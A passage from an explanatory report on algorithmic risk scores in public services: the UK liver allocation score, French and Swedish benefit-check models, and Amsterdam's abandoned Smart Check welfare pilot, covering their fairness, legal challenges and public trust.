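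The paper says that relative gaps can become arbitrarily large when resources are scarce. In its own example, however, halving the supply of homes halves everyone's chances and leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged, as long as the homes run out within the top category. The ratio becomes extreme only when hardly anyone from one group is in that category.

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, study scores that rank people individually, which is closer to the liver scheme. When few people can get help, they derive the relation

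D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

Here D is how many times more likely a member of one group is to get help than a member of the other, and t is the cut-off score, which rises as help gets scarcer. The accuracy of the ranking is ρ, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect order, and Δ is the difference between the groups' average risk. Because the three terms multiply, any improvement in accuracy widens the gap more when help is scarcer.

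The simulation has 10,000 people in each group, with risks normally distributed around averages of 0.8 and 0.3. The table gives values of D calculated from those assumptions.

| Share of people helped | Poor ranking (ρ = 0.2) | Perfect ranking (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 3.9 |

Random errors cause a risk score to rank some lower-risk people too high, and these people come more often from the group with the lower average risk. A precise score removes those errors, so nearly everyone at the very top of the ranking is from the higher-risk group.

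The same pattern appeared in two sets of real data. One was a model of breast cancer deaths built from American records of 118,662 white and 16,820 Black patients. If only the 5% at highest risk got priority, 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients would receive it. The other covered 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency, whose case notes a language model had rated for lack of progress. At the same cut-off, 9.1% of families served by the inner-city teams and 3.2% of the others would get extra help. Only about 29 families would get that help, so the second result is shaky. In both cases, the researchers varied accuracy by adding random noise to an existing score rather than comparing an old model with a better one.

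Whether these gaps are unfair depends on whether the difference in risk is real. If Black patients are more likely to die of breast cancer, an accurate ranking should give them priority more often, and a lottery would leave more of the sickest without help. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show whether a gap is good or bad. The result is most worrying when the difference between groups is partly a measurement error, as it may have been in Los Angeles, because scarcity then magnifies the effect of the error. An audit done when half the applicants get help could find a modest bias that would be large if only a few did.

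The formula also treats allocation as a single selection, but the service considers people still waiting each time a liver or home becomes available. A patient who narrowly misses one liver may get another a week later, so the gap in who eventually gets help can be smaller than the gap in any one round. The gap can persist, though, if new people with higher scores keep arriving.

Livers have become scarcer in the part of the system that uses the score. Brain-death donors fell from 785 in 2021/22 to 636 in 2025/26, while donors whose hearts had stopped rose from 612 to 793 (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data*, 2026). A newer technique lets a damaged liver recover before surgeons remove it, and the service estimates that wider use could allow about 150 more transplants a year. Extra livers would reduce the number of people who miss out, which changing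 the formula cannot do.

Moon and colleagues suggest putting people with similar scores into one band and drawing lots within it. This would narrow the gaps between groups and be easy to explain, but it would sometimes pass over the person at greater risk. The liver scheme's random draw for variant syndromes shows that a health service can use chance openly, although it draws between types of patient, not individuals.

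### What patients and homeless people think

The liver review invited patients, families and staff to complete a survey, and in September 2025 the service presented its draft in two webinars, one open to donors' families and the public. The patient groups' joint response gained 103 signatures in a week. Because people chose whether to take part, their views show what the objections are but not how many patients share them.

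The objections are partly about waiting time. Many patients feel that a long wait should count for something, but the designers left it out for most patients because time on the list does not help to predict need, utility or benefit. That reasoning is sound if the only aim is to save lives, but it is less convincing to someone who has lost a job and a social life while others moved ahead, and who cannot find out why.

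The patient groups warned that an opaque score could damage trust between patients and doctors, and wanted a clearer explanation to maintain confidence in organ donation. Nobody appears to have measured whether the score affected either. The number of deceased donors is a rough check, since people who had lost faith in the system might refuse to donate. That number rose slightly, from 1,397 in 2021/22 to 1,429 in 2025/26, but it depends on who dies in hospital and how, as well as on consent, and few potential donors will have heard of the score.

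The evidence for Los Angeles comes mostly from interviews and consultation. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks interviewed homeless people there for *Automating Inequality* (2018), including a man who had answered the questionnaire three times and still lived in a tent. The team that designed the questionnaire's replacement consulted outreach workers and people who had been homeless. Their views could improve the wording of the questions but can't show how many applicants thought the ranking was fair, or whether being passed over made people less willing to answer again.

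## France and Sweden: scores that pick benefit recipients for checks

A high score in the French and Swedish benefit systems has led to an investigation, whereas a high score on the UK's liver list leads to an offer of surgery. France's family benefits fund scores the households it pays and uses the results to choose which ones its staff check. Sweden's social insurance agency similarly scored parents who claimed benefit for days at home with a sick child, until it withdrew its model in 2025. The scores did not decide who was entitled to benefits, but people under investigation have to prove their circumstances, and their payments may stop in the meantime.

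### How the French score works

The national fund, Cnaf, oversees 101 local funds, which paid €108.6 billion in 2024 and now serve 13.8 million households. Much of this money depends on income and family situation, which recipients partly report themselves, so mistakes are common. France's data protection authority authorised an early version of the score in 2010. The current version has been in use since January 2026. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), it predicts whether a household has been overpaid by more than €600 over six months.

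Cnaf calculates the score with logistic regression, which gives each fact about a household a fixed weight and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A score closer to 1 means an overpayment is more likely, as the lawyer Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh explains in *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), the filing that opened a court case against the system. Cnaf recalculates the score every month.

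Since March 2025, claim forms for two of the main benefits, the RSA (a minimum income) and the *prime d'activité* (a top-up for low-paid workers), have arrived with the household's income already filled in. Cnaf therefore uses a model with 17 factors for the months before the change and one with 11 factors for the months after it. The score covers the previous two years and weights each model by the number of months it applies to. The older model counted for about a quarter of the score in September 2026 and will drop out in March 2027.

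The weights are easiest to read as odds ratios. The odds of an overpayment are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't, and a factor with an odds ratio of 2 doubles them. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) lists many of the ratios Cnaf has published, including these:

| Factor | Months before pre-filled forms | Months after |
|---|---|---|
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
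| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Benefits of €200–1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| *Prime d'activité* above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The odds ratios multiply. Suppose a household with none of these features has a 2% chance of a large overpayment. Another household is a couple with one partner out of work, €900 a month in benefits, including €300 of *prime d'activité*, and two recent moves on or off the RSA. Their odds would be about 11 times as high (1.3 × 1.8 × 2.6 × 1.8), giving a score of about 18%. A household whose only listed feature is an income of twice the minimum wage would score 0.8%.

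The €600 threshold explains part of this difference. It equals €100 a month over six months, so a household that receives €90 a month can never reach it, one that receives €200 reaches it only if half the payment is wrong, and one that receives €1,400 reaches it with an error of just 7%. The score therefore rises with dependence on benefits even if everybody makes mistakes of the same relative size. Cnaf also presents the tool as a way to find money that it owes to claimants, but the model predicts only overpayments, so it does not direct officials to people who receive too little.

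Cnaf left out nationality, gender and address to limit the risk of discrimination. It also left out earlier checks and disputes, and behaviour such as how often someone logs in to their account. Campaigners had criticised an earlier version for raising the scores of people who combined disability benefit with work. That combination does not appear on either of the 2026 lists.

One of the new factors penalises people for changing the fund's data on their income. If a household lowers its pre-filled income by €150 on at least two quarterly forms, its risk of being targeted rises 2.9-fold, according to the minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee (Cnaf, 2025). According to the minutes, such corrections are rare and mostly wrong, which explains why they predict overpayments. But a worker whose employer did report too much pay must either lose benefit or accept a higher risk of being checked.

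### What a high score leads to

The score prompts fewer than 1% of Cnaf's checks, as the agency stresses, but most of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons with other agencies' records, which a household may never notice. Officials carried out 2.5 million checks by asking for documents or meeting the person. The score prompted 6.5% of those, or about 160,000, roughly one recipient household in 85. In 2021 it prompted 254,158.

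During a home check, the official may look through any document in the home, question the neighbours and even count the toothbrushes in the bathroom, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh in *Mémoire en réplique*, a later filing in the same case. He argues that most checks prompted by the score are home checks.

In a study commissioned by Cnaf, the sociologist Vincent Dubois found that officials tended to presume fraud in the households selected by score and to investigate accordingly. One employee described colleagues thinking that if they had been sent to a household, there must be something to find. The model estimates only whether a payment was too high, which is no reason to suspect a lie. In Michigan, the computer system, rather than officials, treated errors as fraud.

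### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, 15 organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to make Cnaf abandon the score. They argued that the score amounts to an automated decision, is out of proportion to its purpose, and is discriminatory.

European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Cnaf replied that a person decides whether to open a check and that officials do not see the scores themselves. It gave the court figures on how many people in each score band its staff had checked within a year:

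| Score | Checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9–1 | 63% |

Cnaf says the 37% in the top band who were not checked prove that staff use their discretion. The claimants point out that the share checked rises from band to band. They also cite a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a probability can itself be a decision. The figures are too coarse to settle this, since they combine all types of check and all local funds, whose cut-offs differ. The ethics committee's minutes are better evidence. They record that officials get the files in order of score and check nearly all of the top 1%, so for those households, at least, the ranking effectively determines who is checked.

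The claimants' evidence of discrimination comes largely from Cnaf's own statisticians. An internal study from October 2025 compared the 5% of households with the highest scores to all recipients. Lone parents, especially women, were over-represented in the high-scoring group, as were unemployed people, households with children and people with incomes up to the minimum wage. So were couples with at least one foreign partner and households with a member from outside the EU. Since the model does not use gender or nationality, other factors must be acting as proxies for them. Cnaf told the court that the study was unreliable, but the study covered every recipient in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the result.

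Cnaf's better defence is that these gaps are inherent in its work. It told the court that its targeting tends "by construction" to fall more on low-income households than on better-off ones. It added that the score selects households with no income less often, and that choosing people at random or by the size of their benefits would put pressure on other groups. It also argued that it needs facts such as family situation and income to calculate benefits. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh accepts using these facts for that purpose but not for choosing whom to investigate, because people treated as suspects on these grounds are worse off than others.

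If the court accepted this argument in full, scoring would be hard to use legally for any means-tested benefit, because French law protects people from discrimination on grounds of economic vulnerability, and a model that ignored income and benefit amounts could hardly predict overpayments. Under the narrower argument about indirect discrimination, Cnaf could keep the score if it showed that the extra checks on protected groups are necessary and appropriate. The Défenseur des droits, an independent official who handles complaints about discrimination, concluded in October 2025 that Cnaf had not given enough information to show this.

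The case has so far made the score more transparent but has not stopped its use. Cnaf had refused to disclose the code in use, but on 15 January 2026 it published the new version, which the claimants immediately used in their next brief. Two weeks later they were still waiting for the version it had replaced. In *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net welcomed the publication but called transparency alone insufficient. Ten more organisations had joined by then, and the coalition wanted the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe. La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling had been reported by early December.

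The lawsuit may not be the only reason Cnaf published the code. Cnaf says it introduced the new model because of the pre-filled forms and published the code because of an ethics policy it began in 2025. That policy followed years of press investigations and the start of the lawsuit, so outside pressure probably played a part.

### Sweden's model for parents of sick children

Sweden's temporary parental benefit replaces income for parents who stay off work to look after a sick child. The agency, Försäkringskassan, decides many of these claims without human involvement, so officials look at the files mainly during checks. It used machine learning to choose some of the claims to check.

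In November 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of whom the model selected. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree, and that it also wrongly flagged these groups more often. The higher rates of false positives are stronger evidence of bias than the number of checks, because mothers may claim this benefit more often than fathers, which would lead to more checks on women.

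The Inspectorate for Social Insurance, which oversees the agency, had already concluded in 2018 that the selection method did not treat people equally. The agency dismissed the analysis as flawed and kept using the model for about seven more years.

The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, moved faster. It opened an inquiry in June 2025 with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, that cited the Lighthouse Reports article as one reason. The benefits agency stopped using the model during the inquiry, and IMY then closed the case with a two-page decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. Parents no longer face the score, but IMY never ruled on whether it was lawful, so the benefits agency has no precedent to follow if it builds another.

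### More errors found per check

Agencies defend scores mainly on efficiency. Officials can check only a small share of recipients, and a good score directs them to the files most likely to contain a mistake. An invented example shows how agencies and their critics can both be right. A fund pays 100,000 households and can check 2,000 of them. Overpayments are more common among the 20,000 households with unstable incomes. The fund could choose which households to check at random or by score.

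| | Unstable incomes | Stable incomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| With a large overpayment | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| **Lottery:** households checked | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Overpayments found | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correctly paid households checked | 340 | 1,560 | 1,900 |
| **Score:** households checked | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Overpayments found | 720 | 80 | 800 |
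| Correctly paid households checked | 880 | 320 | 1,200 |

Choosing households by score instead of by lottery uncovers eight times as many overpayments and leads to checks on 700 fewer correctly paid households. But among correctly paid households, the score raises the chance of a check from 2% to 5.2% for those with unstable incomes and lowers it to 0.4% for those with stable incomes. The first group is almost 13 times as likely to be checked as the second.

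As in the Netherlands, how much this matters depends on what happens to people after they are flagged, so agencies could answer part of the criticism by making the checks less harsh, without changing the model.

The example also assumes that the score finds far more than random selection would, and neither side in France has established this. Cnaf reported detecting €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up 13% from 2024, despite making fewer checks (Cnaf). The new model cannot have caused the increase because it started only in January 2026, and the total includes cases that came from tip-offs and automatic comparisons. The claimants use Cnaf's own statistics to argue that the score performs poorly compared with its other methods. Since Cnaf already selects some recipients at random, it could publish how many overpayments each method finds per hundred checks of the same type.

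Random checks would also help with the complaint that scoring models learn from past suspicion. Cnaf dropped earlier checks from its list of factors, but this does not fully answer the complaint, because the model may still learn from a skewed set of detected overpayments, as the Dutch one could have done. Random checks would provide examples without this skew, though they cost more because most of them find nothing.

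Better data would not answer the objection that scores penalise people with unstable lives. Cnaf describes repeated moves on and off the RSA as a sign of unstable circumstances, and self-employment as a sign of irregular income. People in these situations probably make more mistakes because they must report more changes under complicated rules. The *prime d'activité* carries the highest ratio in the older model, ahead of the RSA, so the working poor can receive higher risk scores than people with no earnings. The working poor are more likely to be overpaid, but in large part because the state asks them to predict or document an income that varies.

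This is a reason to prevent the errors. If the French forms arrive with the correct income already filled in, fewer people can get it wrong and the fund has less need to choose people to investigate. Försäkringskassan, the Swedish agency, lists better checks using information from employers among its measures in *Rätt från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans* (2026). The agency can compare a parent's claim to have missed work on Tuesday with the employer's record, whatever the parent's sex or education. Unlike Robodebt's yearly averages, these records cover the same days or months as the claim.

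Dropping the score would not necessarily make selection fairer, because one alternative is to rely on tip-offs. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that French police ask for several thousand checks on benefit recipients each year. Officers need only suspect that someone is claiming unlawfully, and the group says the practice falls mainly on young people from ethnic minorities and residents of poor neighbourhoods. In November 2026 it went to court over the agreements that allow police and benefit offices to share information. Outsiders can at least see the weights of a published score, which gives them much more to examine than an officer's suspicion does.

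A working group of Cnaf's ethics committee heard in November 2025 that the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights body, had since 2017 encouraged agencies to give up such targeting, which would mean choosing people at random or justifying the score very rigorously (Cnaf, 2025). The meeting's minutes also include a warning that a court could treat the score as an automated decision even though a person is involved. Choosing some people at random and the rest by score would reduce the burden on people with unstable incomes and let the agency check every year whether the score was worth using. In the invented example, a system that chose half of the checks at random would still find about 450 overpayments if the score worked equally well for the other half.

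### Where both systems stand, and what is known about trust

France is extending the method while its legality is still disputed. The employment agency, France Travail, has tested a similar score on 7,000 files and could apply it to more than six million jobseekers, according to Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026).

Sweden has dropped the model for parents but still uses data to direct its checks. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), a report to the government, mentions data-driven methods for forecasts and for various kinds of check. The government had asked the agency to explain how it avoids discrimination. Even without the model, the agency's decisions to recover money rose in late 2025 and early 2026, mainly because it had hired more staff to handle them.

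The evidence on trust is thin for both agencies. Cnaf's director, Nicolas Grivel, has said that strengthening citizens' trust is one of the fund's responsibilities. The ethics working group warned Cnaf not to underestimate how much distrust such models arouse. According to the Défenseur des droits, a check worries people, intrudes on their private lives and can make them feel like suspects. These informed opinions make it plausible that an undeserved check lowers trust, but they don't measure by how much or for how long.

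Cnaf could measure how checks affect trust by comparing households just above and just below the point where each local fund stops working down its ranked list. The two groups are alike in nearly everything except that more of those above the point had a check. Surveying both groups a year later would show how the check changed their trust in the fund, separately from the difference in trust that already exists between people with unstable incomes and everyone else. The survey could also compare people whose check found a mistake with those whose file was in order, although these two groups would be less alike.

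## Amsterdam: a city's attempt to build a fair fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began work on a fraud score for welfare applications, meant to avoid the faults critics had found in scores elsewhere. The childcare benefit scandal had made the city cautious. It chose a method people could understand, left out sensitive personal traits, tested the model for bias and showed the plan to welfare recipients. In 2023 the city tried the model, called Smart Check, on real applications before stopping that November.

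In Amsterdam a caseworker first reads each welfare application and passes anything irregular to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. The investigation may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

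Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as sparing people debts from overpaid benefits. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

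### The model and its reviewers

Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 factors, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers excluded gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one official then checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated and a third decided.

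The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those files were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Like the tax authority's model, Smart Check could therefore learn officials' past biases, and its explainable design would only make them easier to see.

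The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, and two more meetings failed to persuade its members. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city used algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued with the project.

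### Four measures of the same gap

To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and the test results, shows how much the answer depends on the measure:

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
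| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city decided to equalise the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations should burden all groups equally.

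That is a defensible goal, but the city's measure understates the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants whose applications are correct. Judging from the table, about 60% of non-Dutch files and 47% of Dutch files in this data needed investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of all files in each group, the city's measure would show no gap. But only about 40% of non-Dutch files did not need investigation, compared with 53% of Dutch files, so non-Dutch applicants with correct applications would face a 25% risk of being flagged, against 19% for their Dutch counterparts.

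The model's first version failed even on the city's fairness measure. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

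### Closing one gap and widening another

The team tried to remove the nationality bias by reweighting, which means counting some training files more heavily than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western files and 45 of 100 Western files are labelled "investigation-worthy". Counting each labelled non-Western file as 0.875 of a file and each unlabelled one as about 1.19 lowers the labelled share of non-Western files to 52.5%. Weights of about 1.17 for labelled Western files and 0.86 for unlabelled ones raise the Western share to the same figure. The model should then rely less on factors that mainly stand in for nationality.

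In testing, this nearly equalised wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, according to Lighthouse Reports. So did the gap between full-time parents and people without children. The city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

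An invented example shows how this can happen. It has 400 people with correct applications, 100 in each of four groups. At first the model relies mostly on frequent changes of address, which are more common among the non-Western applicants. After reweighting, it relies more on low savings, which are more common among the parents. The model wrongly flags 60 people both before and after reweighting.

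| Wrongly flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western parents | 20 | 18 |
| Non-Western people without children | 20 | 12 |
| Western parents | 14 | 22 |
| Western people without children | 6 | 8 |
| **All non-Western applicants** | 20% | 15% |
| **All Western applicants** | 10% | 15% |
| **All parents** | 17% | 20% |
| **All people without children** | 13% | 10% |

The nationality gap closes completely, while the gap between parents and others grows from 4 points to 10. Non-Western parents barely benefit, although non-Western people as a whole do. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

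A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, but reweighting adds no new information about applicants, so it tends to move mistakes from one group to another. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found, using simulated data, that reweighting could shift errors onto smaller groups in which true cases were more common. According to the paper, reweighting may also correct harm when the records undercount a group's true cases. Amsterdam could not be sure whether its labels were too harsh on migrants, so it could not know whether reweighting would correct harm or shift errors onto other groups.

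### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, matching the pattern caseworkers had shown. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The model also flagged more people than the city had planned, and its flags were barely more likely to be right than caseworkers' had been. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging someone was too low, because the model had learned from files in which problems were far more common than in real life. Raising it would have led to fewer investigations but might not have removed the new bias.

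The city's evaluation was more positive. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This conflicts with Lighthouse Reports' account, because more flags with much the same success rate should produce more false positives. Lighthouse Reports published its figures and the city's summary has none, which is a reason to prefer Lighthouse Reports' account. But the city ran the reporters' tests itself and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two were never compared on the same files, whereas the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model.

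The city had a point that the evidence of bias was inconclusive, because 1,600 applications are few for measuring it. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, that would be 80 men, and a rate 22% higher among women would mean 98 women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. If it had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. A small pilot can seldom prove that a model does not discriminate, and Paul de Koning, who managed this one, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

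### Objecting to the score itself

The Participation Council's objection did not depend on these results. In its letter, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told reporters that the council had distrusted the plan from the start.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, replied that stopping it meant going back to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' biases. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated and said the council had always said so.

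The officials' reply is a strong answer to critics who rejected the model only because it was biased. It also answers part of the privacy complaint, since caseworkers already read every application. It doesn't answer de Zwart's objection that the state should not judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour. Nor does it answer Henk Kroon, an advocate for recipients, who fears that officials could hide behind "digital walls". Caseworkers also generalise from earlier applicants, but an applicant can ask a caseworker for an explanation. De Zwart's objection has since gained support. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*, reports that Amnesty now wants governments to give up risk profiling altogether, and notes that there is little evidence that it works.

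### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. The team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. Groot Wassink later said that a pilot showing enormous bias would have been very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

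Amsterdam still uses other algorithms. In October 2023, the municipal government told the city's audit office that doing without algorithms was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Since July 2025, it has used a program that identifies eligible requests for local tax relief, and an official makes the final decision (Algorithm Register, *Discharge advice tool*).

### An open procedure that did not persuade

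Tyler's account of procedural justice would predict more acceptance than Amsterdam got, since recipients could speak before the pilot and the developers acted on some of what they said. But recipients could influence only which variables the model used, not whether it should exist. The elected city council also had little say, because officials informed it only in March 2023, the month they had set for the launch.

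Residents seem to care more about whether the city uses an algorithm, a decision it kept for itself, than about how the algorithm is designed. In May 2023, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* found that 64% of respondents wanted a say in that decision, while 43% wanted input into the design. Nine in ten wanted to be able to contest a decision made with an algorithm. These figures are rough because only 99 people answered, all from a panel that regularly takes city surveys.

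The Participation Council spoke for recipients, but nobody polled the recipients themselves, and respondents to the city's survey were divided, so it would be too strong to say that the public rejected the model. Some respondents accepted algorithms if people checked them and citizens could appeal, while several said the childcare benefit scandal had reduced their confidence in algorithms and in government. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. If so, no bias test could have given the city the trust it needed, because other parts of the state had already lost it.

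Openness probably hurt the project but helped the city's reputation among people who followed the project closely. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city handed over its code immediately and ran reporters' tests on data it could not legally share. Critics got precise figures about a failure, but reporters also credited the city for trying. Even de Zwart granted that it had used every responsible-AI tool available.

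Most residents probably did not notice. In the same survey, taken during the pilot, 94% had never heard of the register in which the city had published Smart Check. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that the register's entries are incomplete. Smart Check's entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do, and gives no pilot results.

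No published survey appears to compare recipients' trust in the welfare department before and after the pilot, although the city council had asked for information about residents' trust in the service (Gemeente Amsterdam (2020)). The Participation Council no longer exists. The city executive proposed abolishing it on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the pilot ended (Gemeente Amsterdam (2024)), but no public evidence links this proposal to the decision to end the pilot. Caseworkers screen applications again, and by June 2025 the city had several times postponed its promised report on their biases.

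## How the disputes reached the press and social media

Amsterdam gave reporters its code and ran their tests for them. Most agencies gave outsiders much less access, so lawyers, journalists, campaigners and the people affected had to find the faults themselves and convince editors and politicians that the faults mattered. That process took less than a day in England and more than ten years in the Netherlands and France.

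The table shows the time between the first year a system harmed people and its first sustained coverage in national media. Both dates involve some judgement, especially where a system ran unnoticed for years.

| System | First harm to national attention | Who brought it out | What made it a political problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | 2004 to 2018: 14 years | A lawyer, two MPs and two reporters | A state secretary's resignation and a parliamentary inquiry |
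| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 to 2016: about 18 months | Recipients, an MP, reporters and online volunteers | Labor's campaign and the government's retreat in court |
| A level grades, England | August 2020: the same day | Pupils and schools | Street protests and university deadlines |
| Unemployment fraud, Michigan | 2013 to 2016: about 3 years | Legal advocates and local reporters | A federal lawsuit and the state's own review |
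| Home care, Arkansas | 2016 to 2018: 2 years | Legal Aid lawyers | Court orders against the formula |
| Liver score, UK | 2018 to 2023: 5 years | Patients and medical researchers | Little; the dispute stayed mostly within the health service |
| Housing questionnaire, Los Angeles | About 2013 to 2018: 5 years | A political scientist, later reporters | Little beyond the city |
| Benefit checks, France | 2010 to 2023: about 13 years | Campaigners and reporters | A lawsuit by 15 organisations |
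| Parental benefit checks, Sweden | 2018 or earlier to 2024: at least 6 years | Reporters | A data protection inquiry |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | 2023 to 2025: 2 years | The city, then reporters | Fear of another scandal, before any national coverage |

Early attention did not guarantee an early remedy, since Robodebt continued until November 2019.

### Files, questions and headlines in the Netherlands

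Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefit saw only their own letter and debt. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childminding agency in Eindhoven, could see that hundreds of the agency's customers had lost their payments together. She took up their cases and pressed the tax authority for its files. The Ombudsman's critical report of 2017 dealt with the same agency, but it concerned only 232 families and caused no national scandal.

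Two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats, a party in the governing coalition, and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialists, kept asking ministers about the parents. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began reporting on the affair in 2018. Lawyers can see what happened to their clients but cannot easily find out what ministers knew. Reporters could publish internal documents, and MPs could then make ministers answer for them on the record. Questions from a coalition MP were also harder to dismiss as party politics. Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned 13 months later.

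The risk model became widely known only when Amnesty International published its report in October 2021. By then the affair had already brought down a government, and the public knew it as a story about harsh officials, discrimination and ruined families.

### An Australian summer story

The first public complaints about Robodebt came from people who could not get through to Centrelink. Coatney (2025) writes in *Beyond the fast and the furious* that in 2016 Hack, the youth news team of the public broadcaster ABC, interviewed students and drew on a Reddit thread about the agency's phone line. On 6 December the independent MP Andrew Wilkie issued a press release about complaints to his office.

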